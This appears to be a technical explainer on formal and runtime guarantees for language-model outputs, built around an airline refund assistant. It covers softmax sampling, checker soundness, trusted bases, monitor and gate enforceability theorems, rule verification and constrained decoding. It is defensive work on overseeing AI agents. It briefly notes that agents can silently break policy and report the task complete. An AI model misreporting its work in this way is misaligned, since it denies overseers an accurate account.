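# Formal and runtime guarantees for language-model outputs in decision pipelines

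## What it means to guarantee a model's output in a decision pipeline

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies now connect these models to other software, so a model's output can trigger a refund, a trade, a medical treatment or a machine adjustment. A decision pipeline is the chain of steps from an input to an action with real effects. The model proposes an action, and another program carries it out. Guaranteeing the model's output means establishing that a stated property holds for every proposal the pipeline lets through, under explicit assumptions. A guarantee is a stronger claim than a good track record, but its scope is usually narrower.

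The running example is an airline's refund assistant, which reads a customer's request and outputs a record with three fields: the customer, the amount, and a reason. The customer receives the reason as a message. The airline has four rules.

- **R1.** The amount is at most the price paid.
- **R2.** One customer receives at most $500 a day.
- **R3.** No refund after 30 days, unless the airline cancelled the flight.
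- **R4.** The message promises nothing beyond the airline's policy.

R4 is based on a real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. A man booked a flight after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline did not allow. The tribunal awarded him $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a BC man the wrong information*. More recently, *Courts to Companies* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invented.

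### How a model produces its output

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through a step with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

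P("all") = e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.9 + e^0.1 + e^−0.5) = 0.44

The other three words get 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. None of these probabilities can be zero, because an exponential is never zero. Under softmax, every string of tokens therefore has some chance of appearing, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) uses the term "tail risk" for the resulting chance of drawing a nonsensical token from the long list of unlikely ones.

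Operators can make unlikely tokens less likely by lowering the temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "all" rises to 0.95, while "that" has a probability of about four in a hundred million, which the textbook rounds to zero. Some samplers also discard low-scoring tokens, which makes their probability exactly zero. But this selection depends only on the model's scores, so a forbidden refund amount can remain possible if it scores high enough.

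Another option is to drop the randomness and always take the most likely token. In principle, the same context then gives the same text every time. But Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it and still saw results vary between runs. They attribute this to causes such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and server load. Even perfect repeatability would not help much here, because the model could produce the same violation every time.

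### Why a good average does not cover one output

Suppose the refund assistant follows the rules in 99.9% of cases and handles 2,000 requests a day. On average, it breaks a rule in two cases a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of a day with no errors is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. Although the average compliance rate is excellent, it can't be used to identify which cases break a rule.

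In tests, agents' reliability varies between tasks. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran an agent five times on each of 50 simulated airline service tasks, using gpt-4o-mini, an inexpensive and now old model. It succeeded on 29.6% of single runs, but succeeded all five times on only 8.0% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard and every run independent, the second figure would have been about 0.2%, so the agent was dependable on some tasks and unpredictable on many others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern in an agent running Anthropic's Sonnet, which passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them on every repeat. When the tests were run again, recorded passes tended to get worse and recorded failures tended to get better. These changes nearly cancelled out, moving the pooled score by at most 0.03 for any model,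 so the average alone would have made the agents look stable.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so five successes out of five give 1 and three out of five give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score measures predictability rather than success. Consistency was low across all the models. In simulated customer service, the most recent models broke far fewer rules than the older ones and severe violations were rare, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind of violation. A model counted the violations, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

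*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) states the general proposition that a sampler cannot unconditionally guarantee a valid output if, for any input, it has a nonzero probability of emitting something that a fixed validity test would reject. This is close to a restatement of the definitions, but it means in practice that a guarantee needs a deterministic component outside the sampling.

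### Where a guarantee can attach

There are four places in the pipeline to put that component.

```
customer's request and airline records
        |
model generates tokens   <--  DURING GENERATION
        |                     remove tokens that break the format
finished proposal        <--  ON THE CONTENT
        |                     compare the fields with the rules
        |                <--  ON A CERTIFICATE
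        |                     check evidence sent with the proposal
last step before payment <--  JUST BEFORE THE EFFECT
        |                     allow, block, change or escalate
payment
```

During generation, a token mask (the list of tokens allowed at one step) can set a forbidden token's probability to exactly zero, which softmax alone never does. The mask is applied when only the text so far exists, whereas a check on the finished content can examine the whole proposal and compare it with the airline's records.

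A certificate is extra data that makes a claim easy to confirm. Someone who claims that 8,051 is not a prime number can attach the factors 83 and 97, and the reader only has to multiply them. This check is quick even though finding the factors may take a long time, and the reader need not trust whoever found them. For claims with more logical structure, the certificate can be a formal proof, which a small program called a proof checker confirms line by line.

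The last place is directly before the effect, where a program outside the model, called a gate, decides what happens to the proposal. A gate can use more recent information than an earlier check. Suppose two requests from one customer arrive together and the model proposes a $300 refund for each. A check on either finished proposal finds no earlier refund that day and passes it. A gate that handles payments one at a time has the first payment on record when it reaches the second. As Koomullil puts it, the model proposes but is not "the last writer to the world".

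A check can also come after an action has taken effect, but then it can only inform an audit. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies and counts 15 that check a plan before any of it runs, 8 that check actions as the agent goes along, and 6 that examine the record afterwards. Checking a complete plan in advance leaves time to reject it, but an agent that chooses each step after observing the last one has no complete plan to check.

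### Form, rules and truth

"The output is verified" can mean at least three things. The output may have the right form, with three fields and a number in the amount field. It may obey the stated rules. Or it may be right about the world, which is what the customer and the airline ultimately care about. People often confuse these, but none of them implies the others. A refund of $600 on a $400 ticket can have the right form but breaks R1. A refund can satisfy R3 because the records show a cancelled flight, even though the plane flew and a clerk had entered the wrong flight number. A sentence can correctly describe what the customer is owed and still be useless to a payment program that requires three fields.

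Reddy and colleagues show that a well-formed tool call can still break the rules. In their simulated airline, the tool that cancels a reservation checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the fare type or the timing forbids this. The policy appears only in a document that the model is told to follow. Of the failures they observed, 78% left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error. The transcript showed no sign of a problem, and the agent could well report the task complete.

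Showing that an output follows rules does not show that it is true, and that gap is hard to close. Koomullil distinguishes semantic verification, which would establish that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct, from computational verification, which establishes that an output meets a specification (a precise statement of what must hold) *given the pipeline's inputs*. Koomullil attempts only computational verification, arguing that semantic verification would need a formal description of the world. In one example, a clinical tool reports 95% support for a recommendation while the drug label it retrieved contradicts one of the claims. The arithmetic is correct, but the score counts support and ignores contradiction, so proving that the tool computed it correctly would not show that the recommendation agrees with the label.

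Rules also differ in how fully a program can check them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant for email and payments with a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, much like R2, and a ban on sending personal information to unapproved addresses. A program can check the cap with a counter and a reliable clock. Whether a text "contains personal information" depends on its meaning, so Ray assumes a fallible judge, which is a statistical checker, often another model, that can be wrong. R4 also depends on meaning, while R1, R2 and R3 need only numbers, dates and a cancellation flag.

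### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A checker is sound if it never accepts a proposal that violates the specification (a miss), and complete if it never rejects one that satisfies it (a false block). Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a checker that blocks everything is sound and one that allows everything is complete.

When the checker uses chance, both definitions get an error rate. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, take theirs from complexity theory, where a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim:

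- *Completeness:* there is some prover that, for every true claim, gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- *Soundness:* for every prover and every false claim, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε_s.

In theory, both errors need only be at most one third, because independent repetition can then reduce them. Shu and colleagues keep ε_s below 2^−23, about one in eight million, in their own tests.

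Soundness holds against every prover, so it requires no assumption about the model. A careless model, or one that an attacker has manipulated, is no more able to get a false claim accepted than a good one. Completeness means only that some sufficiently capable prover could succeed in proving a true claim. An airline might therefore install a perfect checker and find that its model seldom produces a certificate that passes.

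Statistical checks trade off false acceptances against false rejections. *SciCheck* (2026), which describes a system for verifying how someone trained a neural network, notes that a stricter check catches more attackers but also rejects more honest work. A language model used as a checker can make both errors at once. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that such a verifier may reject sound arguments and overlook flawed ones when a question is near the limit of its competence, and that its verdicts fell to near chance on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. None of the approaches Dantas and colleagues surveyed was sound, complete and scalable while also capturing what the rules mean and leaving the agent useful.

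Even a sound checker can guarantee an output only if everything it relies on is correct. The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines the term as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system" that together enforce a security policy. For decision pipelines, it makes sense to define the trusted base more broadly, as everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, including the checker, the specification and the input data. For R2, this means the comparison with $500, the ledger of today's refunds, the clock that determines when today began, and the payment program, which must not pay what the checker has refused. The main attraction of this approach is that the trusted base does not include the model. "Trusted" here means only that the guarantee fails if the component fails, not that anyone has shown the component to be trustworthy.

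Koomullil's certificates, which use the proof language Lean 4, rely on Lean's few axioms, standard theorems not yet formally proved in the required form, and cryptographic assumptions such as the strength of a hash function. Further work could in principle remove the last two. Judgements about language, whether by a model or a human expert, stay in the trusted base permanently, and an auditor has to ask what evidence supports each of them.

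### Latency, auditability and trust

Three measures will serve to compare the methods.

**Latency** is the time a method adds before the effect. It excludes the time the model takes to write the proposal, because the airline has to wait for that anyway. Reddy and colleagues' gates read the database and evaluate a condition without calling a model again. Koomullil puts the re-check of a realistic certificate at under a second. A language-model judge adds the time of another round of generation, and a referral to a human employee may add hours.

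**Auditability** means that an outsider can re-derive the verdict. They can do this by repeating a deterministic check on stored data, but not by rerunning the model, because its output can change between runs. In the textbook's four-word example, two independent draws differ about two times in three, and Koomullil calculates that they differ more than 87.5% of the time for a typical next-token distribution at normal temperature. Koomullil's auditor recomputes a digital fingerprint of the model's output, reruns the proof checker, lists the assumptions the proof used, and confirms that the certificate belongs to the response the customer got. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, the prompt or the random seed.

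**Trust** means the assumptions that remain after the check has passed. These are better listed than combined into a score, because they differ so much. For example, "the clock is right" and "the judge understood the message" are both assumptions, but few people would be equally confident in both. Ray uses "certified" only relative to fixed inputs or stated statistical assumptions, not to mean "universal semantic safety".

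### The test case

A customer paid $420 for a ticket thirty-two days ago. The airline cancelled the flight and, earlier today, refunded the customer $130. The model now proposes a $420 refund, with the cancellation as the reason.

The proposal contains only the customer, the $420 and the text of the reason. The price, the payment date, the cancellation and the $130 are in the airline's records, and counting the thirty-two days also requires a clock.

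## Deciding which rules can be enforced and writing them down

The rules for issuing the $420 refund require different kinds of checks. For some rules, a program only needs to check the form of the proposal. For others, it must compare the proposal's data with the airline's records, review a history of actions, or interpret the meaning of a sentence. It makes sense to sort the rules by the kind of check they need before choosing a method, because a method that handles one kind perfectly may be useless for another.

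| Rule | Kind | What a program needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Three fields, amount is a number | Form | The proposal alone |
| R1, at most the price paid | Data in one proposal | Amount and ticket price |
| R3, no refund after 30 days unless cancelled | Data in one proposal | Payment date, today's date, cancellation flag |
| R2, at most $500 a day per customer | History of actions | Every refund to this customer today |
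| R4, no promise beyond policy | Meaning | A reading of the message |

R3 also refers to the past, but the payment date never changes. R2 depends on the pipeline's own earlier actions, so each refund it pays can change the verdict on the next one.

Most rules for such assistants seem to be of the easier kinds. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) identified 126 requirements on agents' behaviour in the policies of three test suites, covering customer service, in-car voice assistants and medical records. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Of those 93, all but five needed only simple measures: comparing a tool call with the database, enforcing a format, asking the user to confirm through a fixed dialogue, or showing a prewritten text. The other five, all medical, needed a check on the order of actions or on where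 information flows. The enforceable share was lowest in the medical policy, which a language model had written (34 of 57, compared with 59 of 69 in the other two combined).

The bigger problem may be that the rules are often not written down. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 61% had no stated requirements. Another 24% had only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe," without defining the word.

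### Rules that depend on meaning

The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, unsupported claims, following a procedure, and common sense. For example, one customer-service policy forbids offering compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, and a program can't reliably tell what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that a program can check, which blocks the compensation tools until the user replies with exactly the word "compensation". That rule is precise, but it will turn away customers who ask in their own words.

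R4 allows a similar trade-off. The airline could write twenty approved messages and let the model choose one by number. R4 would then be a rule about form, and a person would have to judge the meaning of each message only once. However, the assistant could no longer explain an unusual case.

A better checker would not always make such rewriting unnecessary. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, if a model can produce any string, a program can stop all the forbidden outputs and no others exactly when the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right yes or no, and a perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm. For an undecidable policy, every guard errs on infinitely many strings, because if it erred on only finitely many, adding those as exceptions would make it perfect. Policies about what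 code will do when run can be undecidable.

R4 is hard for the more ordinary reason that nobody can list all the forbidden messages, and two employees would disagree about some of them. If messages have at most 500 characters, there are finitely many, so such a list would settle every case. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often a checker errs in practice. Amer and colleagues recommend writing rules about meaning as a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary.

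### Safety properties and bad prefixes

For rules on a history, the main question is whether a violation ever becomes definite. If one customer receives $300 and then $250 on the same day, R2 is broken and no later action can repair it. A sequence that no later action can repair is called a bad prefix. A policy is a safety property if every violation of it starts with a bad prefix. Formally, let P be the set of acceptable infinite sequences of actions. P is a safety property if, for every sequence x outside P, there is a number n such that no continuation of the first n actions of x lies in P.

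The rule "every complaint eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove a violation. However long a complaint has waited, the answer may still come.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break the policy. It shows that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has information only about the current execution up to the present step. It therefore has to reject a violation after finitely many steps, and it can't allow a bad beginning on the chance that later steps will make up for it.

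In one of his examples, from electronic commerce, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service. It can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may do nothing further.

Not every safety property is enforceable either. "No customer waits more than ten minutes" is a safety property, because a violation is clear once ten minutes have passed, but a monitor can't keep time from passing. Schneider points out that a limit counted in execution steps would be enforceable, because the monitor can halt the program before it takes a step past the limit. An airline's promise of refunds within seven days has the same problem as the ten-minute limit, since a gate can detect a missed deadline but can't prevent one by blocking actions.

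Monitors can enforce more rules if they can hold actions back. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied edit automata, which can suppress an action, let the program continue as if it had happened, and insert it later once the sequence has turned out to be acceptable. Database transactions work similarly. Edit automata can enforce every reasonable "renewal" property, where an infinite sequence is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable state. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some others, such as a rule that any run must eventually include an audit.

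A monitor can simulate an action while it checks whether to allow it, but only if nobody outside the system needs to see the action in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't, for example, hold back an email until it has seen the reply.

### What a gate can enforce

Ray adapts this theory to agents whose actions can't be undone. In the model, a gate receives the history of actions that have taken effect, the proposed action, and a fixed list Π of yes-or-no facts from outside, such as whether the airline cancelled the flight. The gate allows the action, blocks it, or substitutes another. A blocked action has no outside effect and leaves the history unchanged.

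The gate is sound if, for every stream of proposals, the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix. It is transparent if it lets every stream that complies with the policy through unchanged at every step. These properties extend a checker's soundness and completeness from single proposals to whole streams.

Theorem 1 states, for any non-empty policy P:

a sound and transparent gate exists ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

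Good(P) is the set of finite sequences that contain no bad prefix. RA[T; Π] is the class of sets that a simple kind of machine can recognise. The machine has finitely many states, a few registers for data, and counters, including a separate counter for each customer or other key. T is the set of comparisons the machine may make, and Π is the list of outside facts. The gate in the theorem must be a deterministic machine of this kind.

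To prove the theorem from right to left, we build a gate that runs the machine for Good(P) alongside the pipeline and blocks any action that would take the machine into its bad state. The gate is sound because every stream that violates P has a bad prefix. It never interferes with a compliant stream, since such a stream never takes the machine into the bad state.

The proof of the other direction is by contradiction. Suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden sequence x has no bad prefix, so every finite prefix of x can be extended to an acceptable sequence. Suppose the actions of x are proposed one at a time. At step t, the gate receives the same history and proposal as it would on an acceptable sequence that begins with the same t actions. Because the gate is transparent, it must allow the action in the acceptable sequence, and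 because it is deterministic, it must also allow the action in x. This holds at every step, so the gate allows all of x, which contradicts soundness.

This shows that P must be a safety property. A finite sequence is in Good(P) exactly when the gate allows every action in it unchanged, so we can recognise Good(P) by running the gate on a sequence and rejecting it at the first action that fails this test.

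Much of this is classical, as Ray acknowledges. The theorem adds a treatment of irreversible actions that carry data, such as amounts. If gates can be any program, the machine condition relaxes to requiring only that an algorithm can decide whether a finite sequence is good. Amer and colleagues prove a matching result for monitors. The theorem assumes that the facts in Π are correct. If one of them comes from a fallible judge reading the message for R4, the theorem no longer covers the actual violation, and Ray handles that case with separate statistical results.

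### Why no gate can ensure a later confirmation

Suppose the airline wants every payment to be eventually followed by a confirmation. Ray uses this rule to show what irreversibility costs. When the first payment comes up, the gate has two options:

- If it blocks the payment, it fails on the stream "pay, confirm", which complies with the rule. The gate is not transparent.
- If it allows the payment, the stream may continue with no confirmation, ever. The money has gone and the rule is broken, so the gate is not sound.

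Replacing the payment doesn't help, because a different action would change a compliant stream and an equivalent payment would bring back the same problem. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but this works only if the payment can wait.

Holding payments may still not work when several overlap. Ligatti and colleagues consider a rule that every resource a program opens must eventually be closed. In an acceptable run with many resources, at least one may be open at every moment. The monitor then never reaches a point where the run so far satisfies the rule, so it can't release what it has held. The airline's rule has the same structure if each confirmation has to name its own payment.

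The solution is to change the rule to a safety property, such as "no payment without a prior confirmation" or "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". The second rule still permits one payment that nobody ever confirms, but it blocks any further payments after that one.

### R2 as a counter

R2 fits the theorem well. The gate keeps one running total for each combination of customer and day:

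```
on refund(customer, amount, day):
    if spent[customer, day] + amount <= 500:
        allow, and add amount to spent[customer, day]
    else:
        block, and leave spent[customer, day] unchanged
```

In the test case, a proposed $420 refund would raise the total from $130 to $550, so the gate blocks it. Each new day creates a new key that starts at zero, so nobody has to reset the counter at midnight. The date comes from a clock outside the rule, and that clock is part of the trusted base.

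The amount must also never be negative. A "refund" of −$300 would lower the total and allow $300 more in refunds, so R2 can limit the total only if a rule on form excludes negative amounts.

### Rules that a gate can run but nobody can analyse

Someone who maintains a rule set will want to check it without running it. The most basic check is whether each rule is non-trivial, meaning that it would block at least one possible sequence of actions, since a rule that can never block anything is probably a mistake.

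Ray proves that no algorithm can decide for every rule whether it can ever fire, if rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. Ray turns an arbitrary two-counter program into a rule whose bad state is the program's halting instruction, so the rule can fire exactly when the program halts, which no general method can predict. The gate can still enforce the rule one step at a time.

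The question becomes decidable for a restricted language that still covers spending caps, rate limits and revocations such as "send nothing after the user withdraws access". In this language, counters can only increase, rules can compare them only with constants, and an action that names a customer can touch only that customer's counters. Two simplifications then make the analysis possible. All totals above $500 are equivalent for R2, so the analysis needs only the whole-dollar values from 0 to 501. If any customer can exceed the cap, one customer acting alone can, so the analysis needs to follow only one customer. The memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules, but the running time may grow much faster.

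A rule writer can easily leave this language by accident. If a refund bounces and the airline subtracts it from the day's total, the counter goes down, which the language doesn't allow. Keeping two rising totals, one for money sent and one for money returned, avoids the decrease, but the rule must then compare the counters, and Ray notes that such comparisons can bring the undecidability back. The simplest remedy is to leave bounced refunds in the total until the next day, which makes the rule slightly too strict.

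### Finding contradictions and gaps

Rules that only forbid things can't contradict each other. Several monitors running together enforce all of their policies, as Schneider observes, and at worst they block too much. Contradictions can arise when a rule requires something. If the airline adds "refund a cancelled flight in full on the day of the request", then a customer with a $600 ticket is owed a payment that R2 forbids. A single case in which it is impossible to follow both rules proves that they conflict.

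Gaps are harder to see because nothing fails. R1 to R4 allow the airline to refund a $420 ticket today and again tomorrow, since each payment is within the price and each day's refunds are within the cap. One way to find such a gap is to state separately what the rules should achieve, and then try to prove that the rules imply it. In this case, the total refunded on a ticket should never exceed its price.

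Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built a rule language for this inside the proof language Lean 4, so that the proofs are about the same rule text the monitor runs. They proved that, for every rule set in the language, the order of the rules doesn't affect the verdict and a denied action leaves the monitor's state unchanged. For R2, the second property means a blocked refund doesn't use up any of the customer's $500.

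Proofs about the rules don't show that the rules' terms match the world. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending, even those deep inside the system. For R2, someone has to list every way money can reach a customer. A refund that an employee issues by phone will break the cap if the counter doesn't record it.

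Testing on examples catches other mistakes, sometimes in the examples themselves. Hong and colleagues tried to recover written rules from the expected answers in a benchmark for sales assistants. They found two almost identical questions about whether a sales lead was qualified. The assistant was supposed to refuse one as a privacy violation and answer the other. No sensible rule fits both, so someone has to decide which response is right before writing the rule.

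### Letting a model propose changes to the rules

Rules also need to change after deployment, and each change could break something that worked. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model propose changes but not adopt them.

One system describes each action as a record with eight fields, including the actor, the data, the recipient and the authorisation. Most fields take values from fixed lists. A rule is a set of conditions on these values plus a decision. For example, a rule might require refusal if the data is confidential and the recipient is external. Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and some possible record satisfies both. Because the lists are finite, a program can check every pair of rules for conflicts, including on records that have never occurred.

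After each round of decisions, the system receives the correct answers for some of the cases, and an update proceeds as follows:

1. The model sees the current rules and the cases they got wrong, and proposes to add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
2. A deterministic verifier rejects the proposal if any rule is malformed or if two rules conflict. It returns the conflicting pair, which goes into the model's next prompt.
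3. The system replays the surviving version on past cases, and scores how many failures it repairs and how many correct decisions it breaks.
4. After up to 30 proposals, the system picks the version whose weaker score is highest.

A new rule still has no effect until enough cases support it. The system estimates the rule's error rate from the cases it covers and activates the rule once the median estimate is at most 5%. This takes 13 supporting cases if none contradict the rule, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do. The standard is lenient, because after 13 supporting cases and no contradictions there is still a 49% chance, under the same statistical model, that the true error rate is above 5%. Requiring 95% confidence would take 58 supporting cases with no contradictions. The estimate is also somewhat optimistic, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, because the cases that support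 a rule may be the ones that inspired it.

They tested the system on recorded agent actions from three safety and security benchmarks, revealing the correct answers for half the cases after each round. By the last round, active rules covered about 80% to 89% of new cases. On a mixture of all three benchmarks, the rules reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the cases they covered, where 1 would mean no wrong approvals or refusals. The best competing system, which stores lessons as natural-language notes for a model to interpret, scored 0.80 on the same cases. Updates broke 3.8% of previously correct decisions, compared with 8.5% for that competitor. Removing the verifier lowered F1 by 0.13 when cases without an applicable rule counted as errors, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by only 0.03. Checking a rule with three conditions took about 0.25 milliseconds.

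The verifier helps a great deal, but it guarantees only consistency. At a score of 0.86, rules that passed the check still make many wrong decisions. A language model also fills in the records, and if it misreads an action, the rules give a repeatable answer based on the wrong facts. Missing information needs particular care because the system treats "unknown" as an ordinary value. A rule that allows sending when the recipient is *not* external therefore also fires when the recipient is unknown, unless its author explicitly excludes that value.

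The rule language is also too limited for the airline. It has no arithmetic and no memory of earlier actions, so it can't express R1 or R2 directly. A trusted program would first have to do the calculations and add a field such as "within daily cap: yes or no". Thirteen good outcomes may justify activating a rule against a new kind of fraud, but they don't justify raising the $500 cap. Someone with authority over the airline's money should approve that change.

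## Forcing the output into a fixed format during generation

A program can check the form of a refund record from the proposal alone, even while the model is still writing it. In constrained decoding, a program removes every candidate token that would break the format, then samples the next token from the rest. Malformed records never appear, so the pipeline doesn't have to detect them and ask the model to try again.

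The operator usually describes the format in JSON Schema. JSON is a text format that puts named fields in braces, and JSON Schema is a standard notation for the fields and types a record must have. A grammar engine, the software that does the constraining, translates the schema into a grammar. For the refund record, the grammar could be:

```
record ::= '{"customer":"' id '","amount":' number ',"reason":"' text '"}'
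id     ::= 'C' digit digit digit digit
number ::= nonzero-digit digit*
text   ::= any characters except quotation marks and backslashes
```

The asterisk means "any number of times, including none". Amounts are in whole dollars and can't have a minus sign, which rules out the negative refunds that would defeat R2's counter.

The engine compiles the grammar into an automaton, a simple machine that reads text character by character and keeps track of its position in the format. Each step of generation then works as follows:

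1. The automaton's position shows what may come next.
2. The engine works out which tokens fit and records them in the token mask.
3. It sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, softmax gives these tokens a probability of exactly zero.
4. Softmax divides by the total for the allowed tokens only, so their probabilities again add up to 1.
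5. The program samples one of them, and the automaton moves forward.

### One refund, token by token

Suppose the model has written `{"customer":"C1042","amount":`. The table shows four steps from the generation of the rest of the record, with invented probabilities and only four candidate tokens per step. The model's own probability is before each arrow, and the probability after masking is after it.

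| Text so far ends in | Allowed tokens | Forbidden tokens | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"amount":` | `420` 0.30 → 0.75; `42` 0.10 → 0.25 | `"$` 0.50; `about` 0.10 | `420` |
| `420` | `,"` 0.24 → 0.80; `0` 0.06 → 0.20 | `.00` 0.60; `}` 0.10 | `,"` |
| `,"` | `reason` 0.55 → 0.92; `re` 0.05 → 0.08 | `note` 0.35; `currency` 0.05 | `reason` |
| `Flight cancelled` | `"}` 0.45 → 0.64; `by` 0.25 → 0.36 | end of text 0.20; `",` 0.10 | `"}` |

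At the start, the model would most likely have written the amount in quotation marks with a dollar sign. The mask removes that option, and softmax scales the remaining 0.40 of the probability up to 1. `420` is three times as likely as `42` both before and after masking.

After `420`, the mask blocks cents, and it blocks the closing brace because the reason is still missing. It allows another zero, since $4,200 is a well-formed amount. The model must stop immediately after the closing brace and can't stop earlier.

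### Why every finished output is valid

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, define a token as allowed if, after adding it, some continuation could still complete a valid output. If A is the set of allowed tokens and s(v) is the model's score for token v, the probability after masking is:

q(v) = e^s(v) / (sum of e^s(w) over all w in A) if v is in A, and 0 otherwise

Every finished output is valid because each token the engine allows keeps the text completable, and the engine allows the end-of-text token only when the text is a complete valid output. This holds for any model, however bad its scores. The trusted base contains the engine, which must compute A correctly, and the grammar, which must describe the format the payment program expects.

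The proof doesn't show that generation ends. Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who warned that failures in this mode are "rarer but more catastrophic", because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output. The refund grammar allows such a loop because the reason can be any length.

Masking also gives different results from letting the model write freely and discarding invalid outputs. In an example from Alpay and Senturk, the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and with "b" 40% of the time. After "a" it stops only 10% of the time, and after "b" it continues with "a" only 1% of the time. Without a mask, 6% of outputs are "a" and 0.4% are "ba", so "ba" makes up about 6% of the valid outputs. With a mask, "ba" appears 40% of the time, because the mask allows either first letter and then forces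 the model to follow "b" with "a", which it would rarely do otherwise.

### Nesting, stacks and awkward tokens

The refund grammar is regular, which means it can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. *WGrammar* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses finite automata for outputs that don't nest, because they take less computation to update than more powerful automata.

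A finite automaton can't keep track of nesting that has no depth limit. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an array, a list in square brackets whose items may be strings or further arrays. After `[[["a"`, the output still needs three closing brackets. An automaton with ten states can't tell eleven depths apart, and any other fixed number of states is also too small at some depth.

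Context-free grammars allow arbitrarily deep nesting because their rules can refer to themselves. They can be matched with a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. The automaton saves its return position on the stack when it enters a rule and removes it when it finishes the rule. General JSON needs a stack, but a finite automaton can handle a schema with a fixed maximum depth, although the automaton may become very large.

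A further complication is that tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols. In the refund example, the token `,"` ended the number and began the next field name. Inside a string, the token `"]` closes the string and then an array, so it is valid only if the string is inside an array. The engine has to look further down the stack to check this. Some tokens contain only part of a character, so XGrammar's automaton reads bytes.

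The simplest engine checks every token in the vocabulary, often 128,000 or more, against the stack at every step. Dong and colleagues measured 65.8 milliseconds per token for an unoptimised engine of this kind. An 8-billion-parameter model took about 6 milliseconds per token on an H100 GPU, so computing the mask would have taken most of the generation time.

The choice of grammar also affects the amount of computation. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same set of strings always give the same masks, but one may need far more computation. For example, a grammar for all strings of the letters a and b can define a string as "a letter followed by a string", which keeps the work per token constant. If it instead defines a string as "a string followed by a string", the same text can be split in many ways, and for an engine that records all of them, the work per token grows with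 the square of the text's length.

### How engines became fast

XGrammar speeds up masking by checking most tokens in advance. For each position in the grammar, Dong and colleagues divide the vocabulary into tokens whose validity depends only on that position and tokens whose validity also depends on the rest of the stack. The engine checks the first group once and stores the results. With the Llama 3.1 vocabulary and a JSON grammar, only 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens fell into the second group.

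Most of those tokens are impossible. Only a few characters can follow a string in JSON, so the engine can reject a token such as `"ab` without checking the stack. This left 120 tokens to check during generation. These steps, together with some simplification of the automaton, reduced the time per mask from 65.8 to 0.018 milliseconds.

The serving software can overlap much of the remaining work with the model's computation. The engine can compute the mask on the CPU while the model runs on the GPU, because both need only the tokens so far. It then applies the mask to the model's output just before sampling. MLC's *Integration with LLM Engine*, a guide from the project that maintains XGrammar, also recommends compiling the grammar while the model processes the prompt.

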